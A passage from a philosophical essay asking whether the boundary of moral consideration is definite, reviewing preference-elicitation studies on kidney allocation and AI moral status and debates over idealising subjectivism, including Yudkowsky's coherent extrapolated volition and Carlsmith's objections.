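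In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) measured a different kind of threshold by asking how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answer was 67% among 825 American adults and 65% among 582 AI researchers. But the standard deviation was almost 30 percentage points in each group, so many people would disagree with a boundary drawn at the median.

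### Three sets of weights and an octopus

Suppose the researcher uses only two features, Birch's function F and its human mechanism N. On this rule a mind counts if

> aF + bN > 0.75

where a and b are the weights. Anna says that a human and a mouse count and that a rock doesn't. Suppose that an octopus has F but not N. The table gives the scores for three sets of weights.

| | F | N | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 |
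|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mouse** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rock** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Octopus** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three sets of weights fit everything Anna has said, but only the first includes the octopus. Many other sets fit too, since a and b only have to add up to more than 0.75. The researcher could ask Anna about a thousand more humans and mice and still not learn whether she would include the octopus, because F and N occur together in all of them. With her ten visits to the ice cream counter, by contrast, more observations of the same kind would have helped.

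A computer program will still produce an answer. Many fitting programs default to small weights when several sets fit equally well. The smallest weights that fit here are just over 0.375 each, which gives the octopus a score of about 0.375 and leaves it out. Anna might then read that her preferences exclude octopuses, although she has never said anything about them and the software's default excluded them.

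To choose among the three sets of weights, the researcher can ask Anna whether the octopus counts. If she says it does, a must be greater than 0.75, and only the first set still fits. But then an artificial system that has F also counts, because it gets the same numbers as the octopus. Anna may object that the octopus is alive and the system isn't. The researcher can add a third feature, L, for being alive, with its own weight c. The human, the mouse and the octopus have L, and the rock and the artificial system don't. Now the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both fit all of Anna's answers about the human, the mouse, the octopus and the rock. The artificial system scores 1 with the first set, so it counts, but only 0.5 with the second, so it doesn't.

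The researcher can close the gap by asking Anna about the artificial system as well. Another gap will open if someone comes across a mind that has only one of two features that had always occurred together. The gaps needn't keep appearing forever, since Anna may not care about any further features, but nobody can tell from her earlier answers whether she does.

These gaps are in what the researcher knows, and the weights don't show whether Anna's attitudes were definite. She may have had a settled view about octopuses all along, and the researcher just hadn't asked the right question. Or her view of octopuses may be like her view of durian, which depended on how she first tasted it.

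### The same questions on ten occasions

The most detailed evidence on whether people have settled moral preferences comes from studies about who should get a kidney. The patients are all human, and participants presumably think that all of them count, so they are choosing whom to favour rather than deciding who counts. Applying the results to the boundary of moral consideration is therefore an inference. People might give less stable answers about octopuses because they have thought less about them, or more stable ones because they hold a firm principle about animals.

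In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two fictional patients, repeatedly, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. In the larger of two studies, 52 of the 82 recruits gave enough answers to analyse.

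Three of the six repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three were meant to be hard. For each easy pair, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person made their more usual choice, so someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure was 50%. Average stability for the hard pairs was between 86% and 88%. Individual figures ranged from close to 50% to 100%, but only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

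Close choices seem to explain this better than carelessness does. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights for each person and found that people wavered more between patients with similar scores, although the researchers had estimated those scores partly from the same answers. People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one of the hard pairs, which suggests they weren't being careless.

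They also trained a computer model on each person's answers from each session, and checked how often the models agreed across every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed about 73%. Models of an imaginary participant who always followed the same rules would have agreed about 89% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from the method. The comparison also understates how much people differ, because the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had more data. Even so, people seem to be less consistent from day to day than they might expect.

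Boerstler and colleagues point out that people's answers about which minds count are least stable in the hard cases, which are also the most informative. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find a boundary, because easy cases, like the human and the rock, don't help much in locating it.

Because easy questions reveal so little, some researchers let a program choose what to ask next. In this method, called active learning, the program picks the question it expects to be most informative, given the answers so far. It would soon stop asking Anna about mice and move on to the octopus. Keswani and colleagues tested active learning on simulated people and found that it can reduce the number of questions needed when the person's preferences are fairly steady and the program's assumptions about how they work are roughly right.

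Active learning did worse when those conditions failed. Some of the simulated people changed their preferences after the first few questions. One version of active learning recovered well if there were few features. But when there were many features and the change was drastic, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because it had relied on outdated answers. It also lost its advantage when a simulated person decided in a way very different from anything the program could represent, for instance by going through a series of yes-or-no questions when the program could only add up scores. A survey about minds could easily have the same problem with changing preferences, since someone considering octopuses and chatbots for the first time may well change her approach halfway through.

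### People who would rather toss a coin

Most elicitation studies make people choose one option or the other. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also answer that they would flip a coin, and they did so in about 30% of cases.

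People who chose to flip a coin between two patients seem to have had some preference, though less than those who picked a patient. In the group that had to pick, 83% of the votes went to the more popular patient. Researchers often assume that people who would flip a coin have no preference and would choose at random if they had to. If so, counting each coin flip in the other group as half a vote for each patient should also give 83%. It gives 77%, which is too low, while ignoring the coin flips gives 89%, which is too high.

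McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the one who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A researcher who had seen only the forced choices would conclude, apparently wrongly, that most people want one extra drink a week to decide who gets a kidney.

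In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave indecision a score of its own. In their general formula, the probability of an answer r is

> P(r) = e^(S_r) / (e^(S_0) + e^(S_1) + e^(S_2))

where S_1 and S_2 are the scores for choosing the first and the second patient, and S_0 is the score for flipping a coin. In the simplest version, S_1 is the first patient's lead over the second, S_2 is the same number with the opposite sign, and S_0 is a fixed number λ. If λ is 1 and the patients are equally good candidates, the model predicts a coin flip 58% of the time. If the first patient leads by two points, this drops to about 27%.

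Other versions predict a coin flip when both patients are good candidates, when both are poor ones, when neither is better in every respect, or when the patients are very different. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, the simplest version best fitted 29 and the version about two good candidates best fitted 22. People who give the same undecided answer may therefore have different reasons for it.

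People who won't say whether a crab counts probably have different reasons. One may find the arguments evenly balanced, another may feel unqualified to judge, and a third may dislike the idea of anyone deciding. If a researcher makes them all answer yes or no, the result will look like a definite boundary, but it may not be one that any of them had in mind.

Interviews give a better idea of how people reach their answers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, reports interviews with 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Ten of them didn't weigh every feature of a patient proportionally. For some, a feature mattered only above or below a certain level. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements, some of whom said that more information about the patients might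 change their decision.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common any of this is, but they suggest ways a weighted sum could misdescribe someone's concern for minds. A man might think that intelligence makes a being matter more, but only if the being can feel something. No fixed weight for intelligence will capture his view, because he gives a clever machine without feelings no credit for its cleverness. A more complicated formula could, but it would take more answers to determine, and more rival versions of it could fit the same answers.

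### Studies of the boundary itself

In *Expanding the moral circle* (2009), the psychologist Simon Laham asked people about the moral circle, psychologists' name for the boundary of moral consideration. Some participants decided which entities to include in the circle, and others decided which to exclude. The two tasks should give the same result, since leaving something out is the same as not including it. Yet across three studies, the people who decided what to exclude ended up with larger circles. They also later rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment.

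A natural explanation is that people act on the cases they feel sure about and leave the doubtful ones where they are. Someone who is unsure about crabs neither adds them to a list of beings that count nor crosses them off one. If so, whether crabs end up on the list depends on whether they were there at the start. Laham asked different groups in each way, so the studies don't show that any one person has two boundaries. But if people's attitudes had already settled every case, the wording shouldn't have made any difference.

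In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) carried out something close to the five steps above. They showed 1,163 Americans pairs of imaginary artificial beings and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person made 13 choices, and the descriptions combined seven of eleven possible features at random. Because the combinations were random, the features didn't always occur together the way F and N do in humans and mice, so the researchers could estimate a separate effect for each.

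All eleven features affected people's choices. People were 24 percentage points more likely to choose a being that acted on moral judgements "to a great extent" than one that didn't do so at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, recognising emotions and cooperating with humans added about 18 each, and having a human-like body rather than no body added 16. Trying to avoid damage, which might seem a better sign of pain than cooperation, added only 12. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a threat and so give them moral consideration only if they behave well.

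Using these weights as a rule for minds in general would be a mistake. A mouse doesn't make moral judgements or cooperate much with humans, so it would probably score below a polite chatbot with a human-like body. The participants considered only artificial beings and may weigh the same features differently in animals. They also chose only which of two beings it would be worse to harm, so even for artificial beings, the results rank the beings but don't show how high one must rank to deserve moral consideration.

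People might not defend some of these weights. Participants were about 12 points less likely to choose a being made for entertainment than one made for companionship, with everything else the same on average. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel might welcome this, since they think moral standing depends on relations. But anyone who thinks a being counts because of what it can feel will see it as a bias. The experiment can't show whether the participants themselves would defend the difference or call it a bias.

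In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues measured weight more ingeniously. Participants chose whether to save ten imaginary aliens of one species from a fire or some number of another species that differed in a single respect. If a participant saved the first group, the next participant was offered one more alien in the second group. If a participant saved the second group, the next was offered one fewer. Over many participants, the number settled around the point at which people were about equally likely to save either group.

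In one experiment, a group of 212 people valued ten aliens that could tell very similar shades of red apart about as much as 16 that couldn't. The group valued ten aliens with the same DNA bases as humans about as much as 12 with different ones. Neither the number of limbs nor a tendency to hide after stealing made a difference, even though people took the hiding as a sign of consciousness. Two separate series of participants mostly gave similar numbers, and a further experiment with 390 people produced much the same pattern. So a group can have quite stable preferences about minds nobody has ever met. But the exchange rate of 16 to ten describes only the group's choices. Each participant decided whom to save at just one number, and many might reject the idea that such lives have an exchange rate.

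In that study, judgements about consciousness were closely linked to judgements about whom to save, except for the signs of self-awareness. Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) found a looser connection. In *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, they put direct questions and moral dilemmas about many different entities to 1,493 people. Consciousness and moral status were strongly associated, but people sometimes gave moral status to things they didn't consider conscious and denied it to things they did consider conscious. The respondents fell into distinct groups that judged in different ways, and their backgrounds helped predict which group they belonged to. A single set of weights fitted to all of them might not describe any of them well, and how to combine such different answers is a separate question.

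Dreksler and colleagues asked members of the public and AI researchers to suppose that an AI system had subjective experience. Each group was still largely divided over whether the system's welfare should be protected for its own sake, which is almost exactly the question of whether it would be a moral patient. The disagreement cannot be about whether the system has experiences, since everyone was asked to assume that it does, although some people may have found this hard to suppose.

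The most recent figures come from The Lion's *Poll* (2026), a news report on a survey of 2,585 people in early June 2026. Among registered voters, 77% thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, and 12% weren't sure. By contrast, *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites an earlier representative survey in which 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI.

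Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but their questions were also very different. One asked about AI that is sentient by definition, while the other asked about "advanced" AI and offered the idea of a tool as the alternative. A person could say yes to the first and no to the second because she doubts that advanced AI will be sentient. Both surveys also asked about legal rights, which people may refuse to a being they think deserves some moral consideration. For example, many people object to hurting mice for fun, but few want to give them legal personhood. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where people routinely left AIs out of the moral circle but still expressed some concern for their welfare.

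### Finding an answer and making one

Elicitation can still be useful. In the kidney studies, people gave nearly unanimous answers to the easy questions and stuck to them for two weeks. Harder questions can also produce a good deal of agreement. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 17% of human answers to 14 of the choices devised by McElfresh and colleagues went against the majority. People would presumably agree at least as much about whether a human adult or a stone counts. Elicitation could probably place many minds on one side of the boundary or the other without much trouble.

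A procedure can also make the remaining cases definite by stipulation. A parliament could publish a list of features, a questionnaire, a method of fitting the weights and a threshold, and pass a law protecting every being that scores above 0.75. There would then be a definite answer to whether the law protected an octopus, provided that the octopus definitely had or lacked each feature. If it was a borderline case of one of the features, the parliament would need a further rule for assigning the number. With enough such rules, the boundary could be as sharp as the voting age, even if individual citizens were unsure where it should lie.

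But some of the answers would then come from the procedure and not from anyone's preferences. If the software tended toward small weights, the law might leave out octopuses for the reason given earlier, and an official defending the law could only point to the software. Defenders of the law could reply that the voting age is also partly arbitrary, and that people accept it because they need a line somewhere. This is partly fair, but a seventeen-year-old only has to wait a year to vote, while an octopus left out by the law would stay left out and might be killed for food.

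Asking someone which minds count can reveal a preference or create one. If Anna already cares about octopuses, a good question reveals this, and she would have given the same answer if the question had been worded differently or asked on another day. If she has no view, the question may prompt her to form one. She then has a preference, but her answer isn't evidence that she had it before she was asked. If she would have formed the opposite view after being asked which animals to exclude instead of which to include, the researcher's choice of wording helped create her preference.

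Repeating a question doesn't always distinguish a settled answer from an invented one, because someone may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled their repeated pairs partly for this reason, but a repeated question about octopuses would be harder to disguise. Laham avoided the memory problem by wording the question differently for different people, but this method shows only that some people's answers depend on the wording, not which people's answers do.

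There is nothing wrong with making up one's mind when asked. Judges do it when a new kind of case comes before them, and a person who has never thought about crabs has little choice. Anna might look into how crabs behave after an injury, decide that they count and stop boiling them alive. The boundary would then be more definite for her. But she couldn't defend her decision by saying that the survey had revealed what she already thought.

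A researcher who wanted to avoid inventing preferences could let people say they are undecided, word the question in more than one way, and ask it again after a few weeks. If Anna gave the same answer about a mind every time, that mind would go on either a list of minds that count or a list of minds that don't. The rest would go on a third list of unsettled cases. But someone would still have to decide how consistent her answers must be. If Anna says eight times out of ten that crabs count, it isn't obvious whether they belong on the first list or the third, and asking her again is unlikely to help.

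## Whether idealised preferences give one answer

Anna wavers about whether crabs count, perhaps only because she is ignorant or in a hurry. She might not waver if she knew how crabs work and had thought the matter through, so it may be worth asking what she would say then.

Philosophers call the view behind this idea idealising subjectivism. Applied to the boundary of moral consideration, it comes to roughly this:

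> A mind is a moral patient relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would care about it for its own sake after learning the facts and reflecting well.

A realist could agree that a well-informed person would care about exactly the right minds, if good reflection led people to recognise moral facts that don't depend on what anyone cares about. An idealising subjectivist thinks the caring explains the moral fact, so that a crab counts, relative to Anna, because the better-informed Anna would care about it.

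On this view, people can be wrong about the boundary. Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot without experiences. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Anna could make the opposite mistake about crabs. She may think a crab is little more than clockwork, but would change her mind if she studied its nerves. Her views may also conflict, like those of the cook who spares mice but not slimy octopuses. In both cases she has something to discover, even if we don't assume any stance-independent moral facts.

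The view may also avoid Birch's problem about the word "conscious". A well-informed Anna could learn that an octopus has the function F but lacks the human mechanism N, and then care about it or not. She wouldn't first have to decide whether "conscious" refers to F or N.

### Forecasting one's own values

Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, treats his moral judgements as predictions of what he would value if he knew more and had more time to consider moral arguments. When he asks whether a fish counts, he isn't trying to perceive an objective moral truth or just expressing how he feels today. To make the prediction concrete, he imagines a large population of copies of himself who learn many facts, consider many arguments, have various other experiences and then collectively advise him.

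He can't consult these copies, so he looks for evidence of what they would say. He starts with his present intuitions, but gives less weight to those he thinks come partly from errors, such as an inborn disgust at spiders. He asks how he might feel if he had been born in another century, or if he belonged to an intelligent species that reproduced very differently from humans. He also looks at how his own values have changed as he has learned more. Human moral concern has widened as knowledge has grown, which might suggest that his would widen too, but he calls this very weak evidence because so much else changed at the same time. Finally, he makes forecasts he can check, such as what he will think about a case two months from now. He rarely goes through the whole procedure, and he used only a small part of it for the judgements in the report.

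Carruthers imagines a man called Phenumb who has conscious sights and sounds but feels nothing when his desires are satisfied or frustrated. Carruthers thinks Phenumb obviously deserves moral concern. Muehlhauser's first intuition was the same, but on reflection he leans towards thinking that Phenumb's consciousness doesn't make him a moral patient if he has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences of any kind. Carruthers thinks people react this way because they can't imagine a frustrated desire without imagining a feeling, so they wrongly conclude that frustration without feeling doesn't matter. If Carruthers is right, reflection led Muehlhauser to a worse view. To find out which view his copies would endorse, Muehlhauser would have to know whether they would make the same mistake.

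### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004) applies the idea to humanity as a whole. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he looks for a goal to give an extremely powerful AI, one that doesn't depend on what people happen to ask for. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

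A volition can also differ from a decision for deeper reasons. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but makes up the reason that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

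The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind is roughly what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky would act on these wishes only where they agree. He describes three things that can go wrong:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred might end up caring about crabs or not, depending on chance events.
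- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might complain if the law protected crabs and also complain if it didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He might accept it at once, accept it after years of study, or find it incomprehensible.

This scheme weighs how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also asks for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand now, that may be a good reason to protect existing cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill the world with them. Where people's wishes depend on decisions they haven't made yet, he wants to leave their options open. If people's idealised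 wishes are too chaotic overall, he wants the AI to stop rather than guess.

Coherent extrapolated volition could give a definite answer about whether mice count morally but none about crabs, and Yudkowsky wouldn't count this as a malfunction. A separate problem is that the answers might also depend on whose volitions it extrapolates.

### New opinions and old ones

*Against asking if AIs are conscious* describes a person who has a well-formed opinion on every purely moral question. Like Fred, this person lacks only ordinary information. But AlexMennen thinks real people also lack some of these moral opinions. Someone who studied an alien mind might develop new concepts, and then new moral views that depended on them. These views needn't have been "inside you all along", so AlexMennen doesn't count forming them as a discovery.

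The example of the untasted durian suggests that this doesn't follow. Anna's liking for durian would be new, but someone who knew her tastes well enough might still predict it today. Similarly, she has never wondered whether a single octopus arm could suffer, and has no opinion about it. Suppose she later learns that most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, and begins to wonder. If every careful way of thinking about the question would lead her to the same opinion, there is already a fact about what she would think. She could discover that fact, even though nobody could find the opinion by searching her present mind.

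AlexMennen raises a stronger objection in the comments, finding two assumptions of Yudkowsky's theory highly questionable: that a person could in principle learn everything relevant to a moral question and form a coherent view, and that small changes in the process wouldn't change that view. If Anna's opinion about the octopus's arm would depend on which biologist she talked to, there is no single fact about what she would think, just as there may be none about durian. So someone who denies that Anna would be discovering her opinion must claim that it depends on how she reaches it, not just that it would be new.

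Even a reliable prediction of what a person would come to want may not show what matters to her. If Anna would love cigarettes after smoking any brand for a month, few people would conclude that she is making a mistake by never starting, because the month would change what she wants without teaching her much about what she wants already. An idealising subjectivist therefore has to explain why some changes show a person what matters to her while others only change what she wants.

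### Why better-informed attitudes should decide

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) doubts that subjectivists can explain why we should idealise a person's attitudes. He compares idealising to looking after a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a good reason to charge their watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a charged watch tracks it better. If the watch's reading made it noon, the watch couldn't be wrong, and there would be no such reason to charge it. Likewise, if attitudes settle which minds count, improving Anna's attitudes doesn't bring them closer to an independent truth.

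Subjectivists could reply that idealised attitudes give more plausible verdicts than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a theory needs a further reason behind it, since otherwise its defenders are just adjusting it until the answers look right. Subjectivists could also point out that people trust their attitudes more when they are well informed. Enoch thinks this is because people implicitly believe in independent values that information helps them track. He allows that a subjectivist who openly proposes to revise ordinary moral thinking is in a better position.

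Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between samples, keep her about equally hungry and vary the order of the flavours, and could even make the test double-blind. These precautions give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, without assuming that a flavour is best independently of her liking or that the tester already knows the answer. Sobel thinks subjectivists idealise people for the same reason, since a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really a desire for that thing as it is.

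This seems to answer Enoch as far as information goes. If a man cares about a chatbot because he pictures a lonely person typing, his concern isn't quite for the chatbot as it is. Once that picture is corrected, his attitude is more plausibly about the chatbot. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

But Sobel restricts the defence to a person's own well-being, and it is harder to extend to other minds. Anna can taste butter pecan and learn what it is like for her. With a crab, she would need to know what boiling water is like for the crab, if it is like anything. She can't experience that herself, and if Carruthers is right, there may be no fact about it to learn. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't be expected to give an accurate forecast, so the defence is weakest for the minds that people are least sure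 about. The defence also doesn't explain why a calm or consistent Anna should have more authority than an equally well-informed Anna who is angry or torn.

Kauppinen answers this in *Fittingness and Idealization* by drawing on David Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate feelings run into practical problems, which they solve by ignoring responses made in some circumstances and trusting those made in others. They don't have to assume that the trusted responses track anything. Different problems call for different ideal judges, such as an impartial spectator for morality and an expert critic for art.

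Two cooks who quarrel about a crab have a practical problem, and agreeing to consult an impartial spectator might help. But impartiality doesn't settle whether the crab is included, so it is no more help here than it was with the coin toss. The cooks could tell the spectator to sympathise with anything that seems hurt or only with beings that can complain, and these instructions would give different boundaries.

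### An adviser who has lived every life

Learning what something is like can also change the person who learns it. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises the theory that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, an Ideal Advisor, would want for her. Rosati begins with choices such as one between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life someone chooses, she will come to value some of what it contains.

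In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. A person ends up with the same tastes whichever flavour she eats. But a woman who chooses a life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that she would stifle in a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both lives fully, her adviser would have to change character so completely between them that no independent personality would be left to prefer either.

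A similar difficulty arises with minds. A keeper who has looked after octopuses for twenty years knows things about them that a fisherman doesn't, though the fisherman may know more about depending on them for a living. Each has also become a different sort of person. An ideal Anna who had fully lived both lives might care about octopuses as the keeper does, or she might have learned not to mind killing them. In a simpler version of the problem, which Sobel mentions, nobody could know from experience what each of their possible first kisses would have been like, because only one can come first.

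Rosati also objects that a person may have no reason to care what her adviser wants. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to, and a man without empathy may be unmoved by what his empathetic adviser wants. This objection seems less troubling for the boundary, since the man's indifference doesn't show what he would care about if he understood more, but it makes it less clear that a boundary based on his adviser's preferences is still his own.

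Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that an Ideal Advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin adds that the objections apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. Theories that require her to know only as much as she can might survive. Anna could meet that condition by reading about octopuses, visiting an aquarium and talking to a fisherman, but she could do these things in many different ways.

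### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith has been drawn to idealising subjectivism, but he finds problems of indeterminacy, circularity and passivity in it. Indeterminacy arises because a person could reflect in many ways and reach different results. Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements and no bad logic. An altruist knows that if he read it, he would become an egoist and think he now saw things more clearly. It isn't clear whether his ideal self has read the book.

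Full information may not be enough for a subjectivist to pick out the right way of reflecting without consulting anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith points out that a being with full information would hardly be human. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe says the patterns are a little like happiness but probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The present Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad. Full information also doesn't settle how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

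If the method of reflection depends instead on a person's present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict, since she can be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about whether crabs count. Even if they are consistent, the theory leaves no way to criticise her present views about reflection, although she might reject them if she saw where they led.

The remaining option is to use whichever method her ideal self would choose, but this is circular because we need a method to work out who her ideal self is. It is like telling people who can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. We could instead require only that the person a method produces would approve of that method, but this test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, because it taught him to care about paperclips.

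Passivity is a different problem. Imagine that Anna knows everything and asks whether she should care about crabs. According to the theory, she should if she would care about them once fully informed. She is already fully informed, so the answer depends on whether she cares about them now. She can't wait for a better version of herself to answer, because there won't be one, so she has to make up her mind. Carlsmith accepts that this problem doesn't affect every version of the view. One based on desires that simply arise in people, for example, might avoid it.

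Carlsmith concludes that a person's ideal selves are best treated as advisers whose advice the person need not follow. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere and see what his actions really do to others, and he would be inclined to listen if the ghost said "don't". He trusts such advisers less as they become harder to understand. A friend was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend was free to reject that self, and the parts of himself that would lead to it. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing.

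This seems right as an account of choosing, but it has less bearing on whether the boundary is definite, because a standard can be definite even if we have to choose whether to follow it. If all Anna's reasonable advisers agreed about crabs, their view would be definite whether or not she took their advice. The more serious threat to a definite boundary is that the advisers might disagree.

### Two arguments in opposite orders

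Suppose Anna is sure that humans and mice count, and has no settled view about octopuses, crabs or artificial systems. She is going to hear two arguments:

- The likeness argument: part of the reason she cares about mice is that they protect their injuries. Octopuses and crabs do too, so she should care about them as well.
- The suspicion argument: people feel sorry for cartoon characters and complaining chatbots, so a show of distress is poor evidence that anything matters. She should care about a being only if what lies behind its behaviour works much as it does in humans. Octopus and crab brains are built on a different plan, and a chatbot has no brain at all.

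Anna reflects sensibly and rather cautiously. She accepts an argument if it fits everything she has already settled, and otherwise she keeps her settled views and narrows the argument until it fits.

If she hears the likeness argument first, she decides that octopuses and crabs count. The suspicion argument then conflicts with that decision, so she applies the argument only to things that people have designed to seem distressed. She therefore still counts the octopus and the crab, but not the artificial system.

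If she hears the suspicion argument first, she leaves out all three. The likeness argument then conflicts with that decision, so she narrows it to animals with brains much like human brains. It still supports her concern for mice but no longer applies to octopuses or crabs.

| | Likeness first | Suspicion first |
|---|---|---|
| **Human adult** | counts | counts |
| **Mouse** | counts | counts |
| **Octopus** | counts | doesn't count |
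| **Crab** | counts | doesn't count |
| **Artificial system** | doesn't count | doesn't count |

Both versions of Anna have heard the same arguments and know the same facts, and neither contradicts herself. If each argument added or removed a fixed amount of concern, the order wouldn't matter, because 3 − 2 is the same as −2 + 3. The order matters here because the first argument changes how she responds to the second.

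A defender of idealisation could say that Anna should consider both arguments together. This would remove the effect of order, but she would still need to decide how much weight each argument deserved, and she couldn't keep thousands of arguments in mind at once. She would also need to learn from experiences, such as looking after an octopus, and she couldn't undo their effects to start again. Muehlhauser's population of copies might do better, since copies who had heard the arguments in different orders could talk to each other. But if half of them had started with likeness and half with suspicion, they might stay divided about crabs.

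### How much agreement would be enough

Convergence would answer the objection that the boundary is indefinite, but only if all acceptable ways of reflecting led a person to care about the same minds. Suppose some ways of reflecting are acceptable and others, such as brainwashing, are not. A mind is then inside Anna's boundary if every acceptable way would lead her to care about it, and outside if none would. Its status is open if only some would. This is like the test for vague words, with ways of reflecting in place of ways of making a word precise. If the two orders above were the only acceptable ways, humans and mice would be inside Anna's boundary, the artificial system would be outside it, and the status of the octopus and the crab would be open.

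Anna's whole boundary would be definite only if she reached a conclusion about every mind. Her conclusions would have to be the same whatever order she heard the arguments in and whichever acceptable method she used. They would also have to last, because if she changed her mind about crabs every time she thought for another year, the theory would have no final opinion to use.

The result also depends on which ways of reflecting are acceptable. If nearly anything is allowed, even the status of humans may be open, because some process could turn Anna into someone who cares about nobody. Allowing only one exact procedure may settle the status of every mind, but someone then has to defend that choice against all the alternatives. Muehlhauser says that a procedure should be designed sensibly and not merely to ensure that people converge. That is fair, but people may disagree about what is sensible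 for the same reasons they disagree about whether crabs count.

Idealised preferences seem much more likely to converge on some cases but not others. Carlsmith thinks that torturing cats would really be a mistake for him, because none of his remotely plausible ideal selves would want to do it, even if they disagreed about much else. He compares this to baldness, which also has clear cases. On this view, reflection would settle some cases but not all, so the objection fails for cats but may succeed for crabs.

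Different people are less likely to agree than different versions of one person. Muehlhauser expects people's idealised values to converge somewhat, but not enough for everyone who read his report within five years of its publication to end up with roughly the same values. If a broad class of people did converge, he says, his view would begin to look like something worth calling moral realism. A subjectivist could still hold that the minds counted because people shared these attitudes, and not the reverse.

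The forum post *CEV* warns that further reflection may push people apart. The further one extrapolates from people's present values, the harder it becomes to make the results agree, partly because people differ more in their distant ideals than in their everyday judgements. The post recommends finding a shared volition first and then extrapolating from it. This might well produce more agreement about which minds count. But a common boundary settled today would probably leave out animals that many people would have come to care about if they had reflected separately, and later shared reflection might not include them.

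Nobody has tested how far people's views would converge under anything close to ideal conditions. Muehlhauser suggests starting modestly, by having several people work through the full version of his procedure more or less independently and publish their judgements on dozens of cases. If they agreed about octopuses and split over crabs, that would be some evidence about which cases reflection can settle. The evidence would be better if they came from different countries and hadn't read the same philosophers, because agreement among people who started with similar views may not be a result of reflection.

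## Whose preferences are asked

Even if reflection gave everyone a settled view about crabs, those views would probably differ, and a society that wanted a single boundary would have to combine them. Somebody would first have to decide whose views to combine. A being has standing if a group counts its preferences when making a decision. Every survey of the boundary described so far gave standing only to humans.

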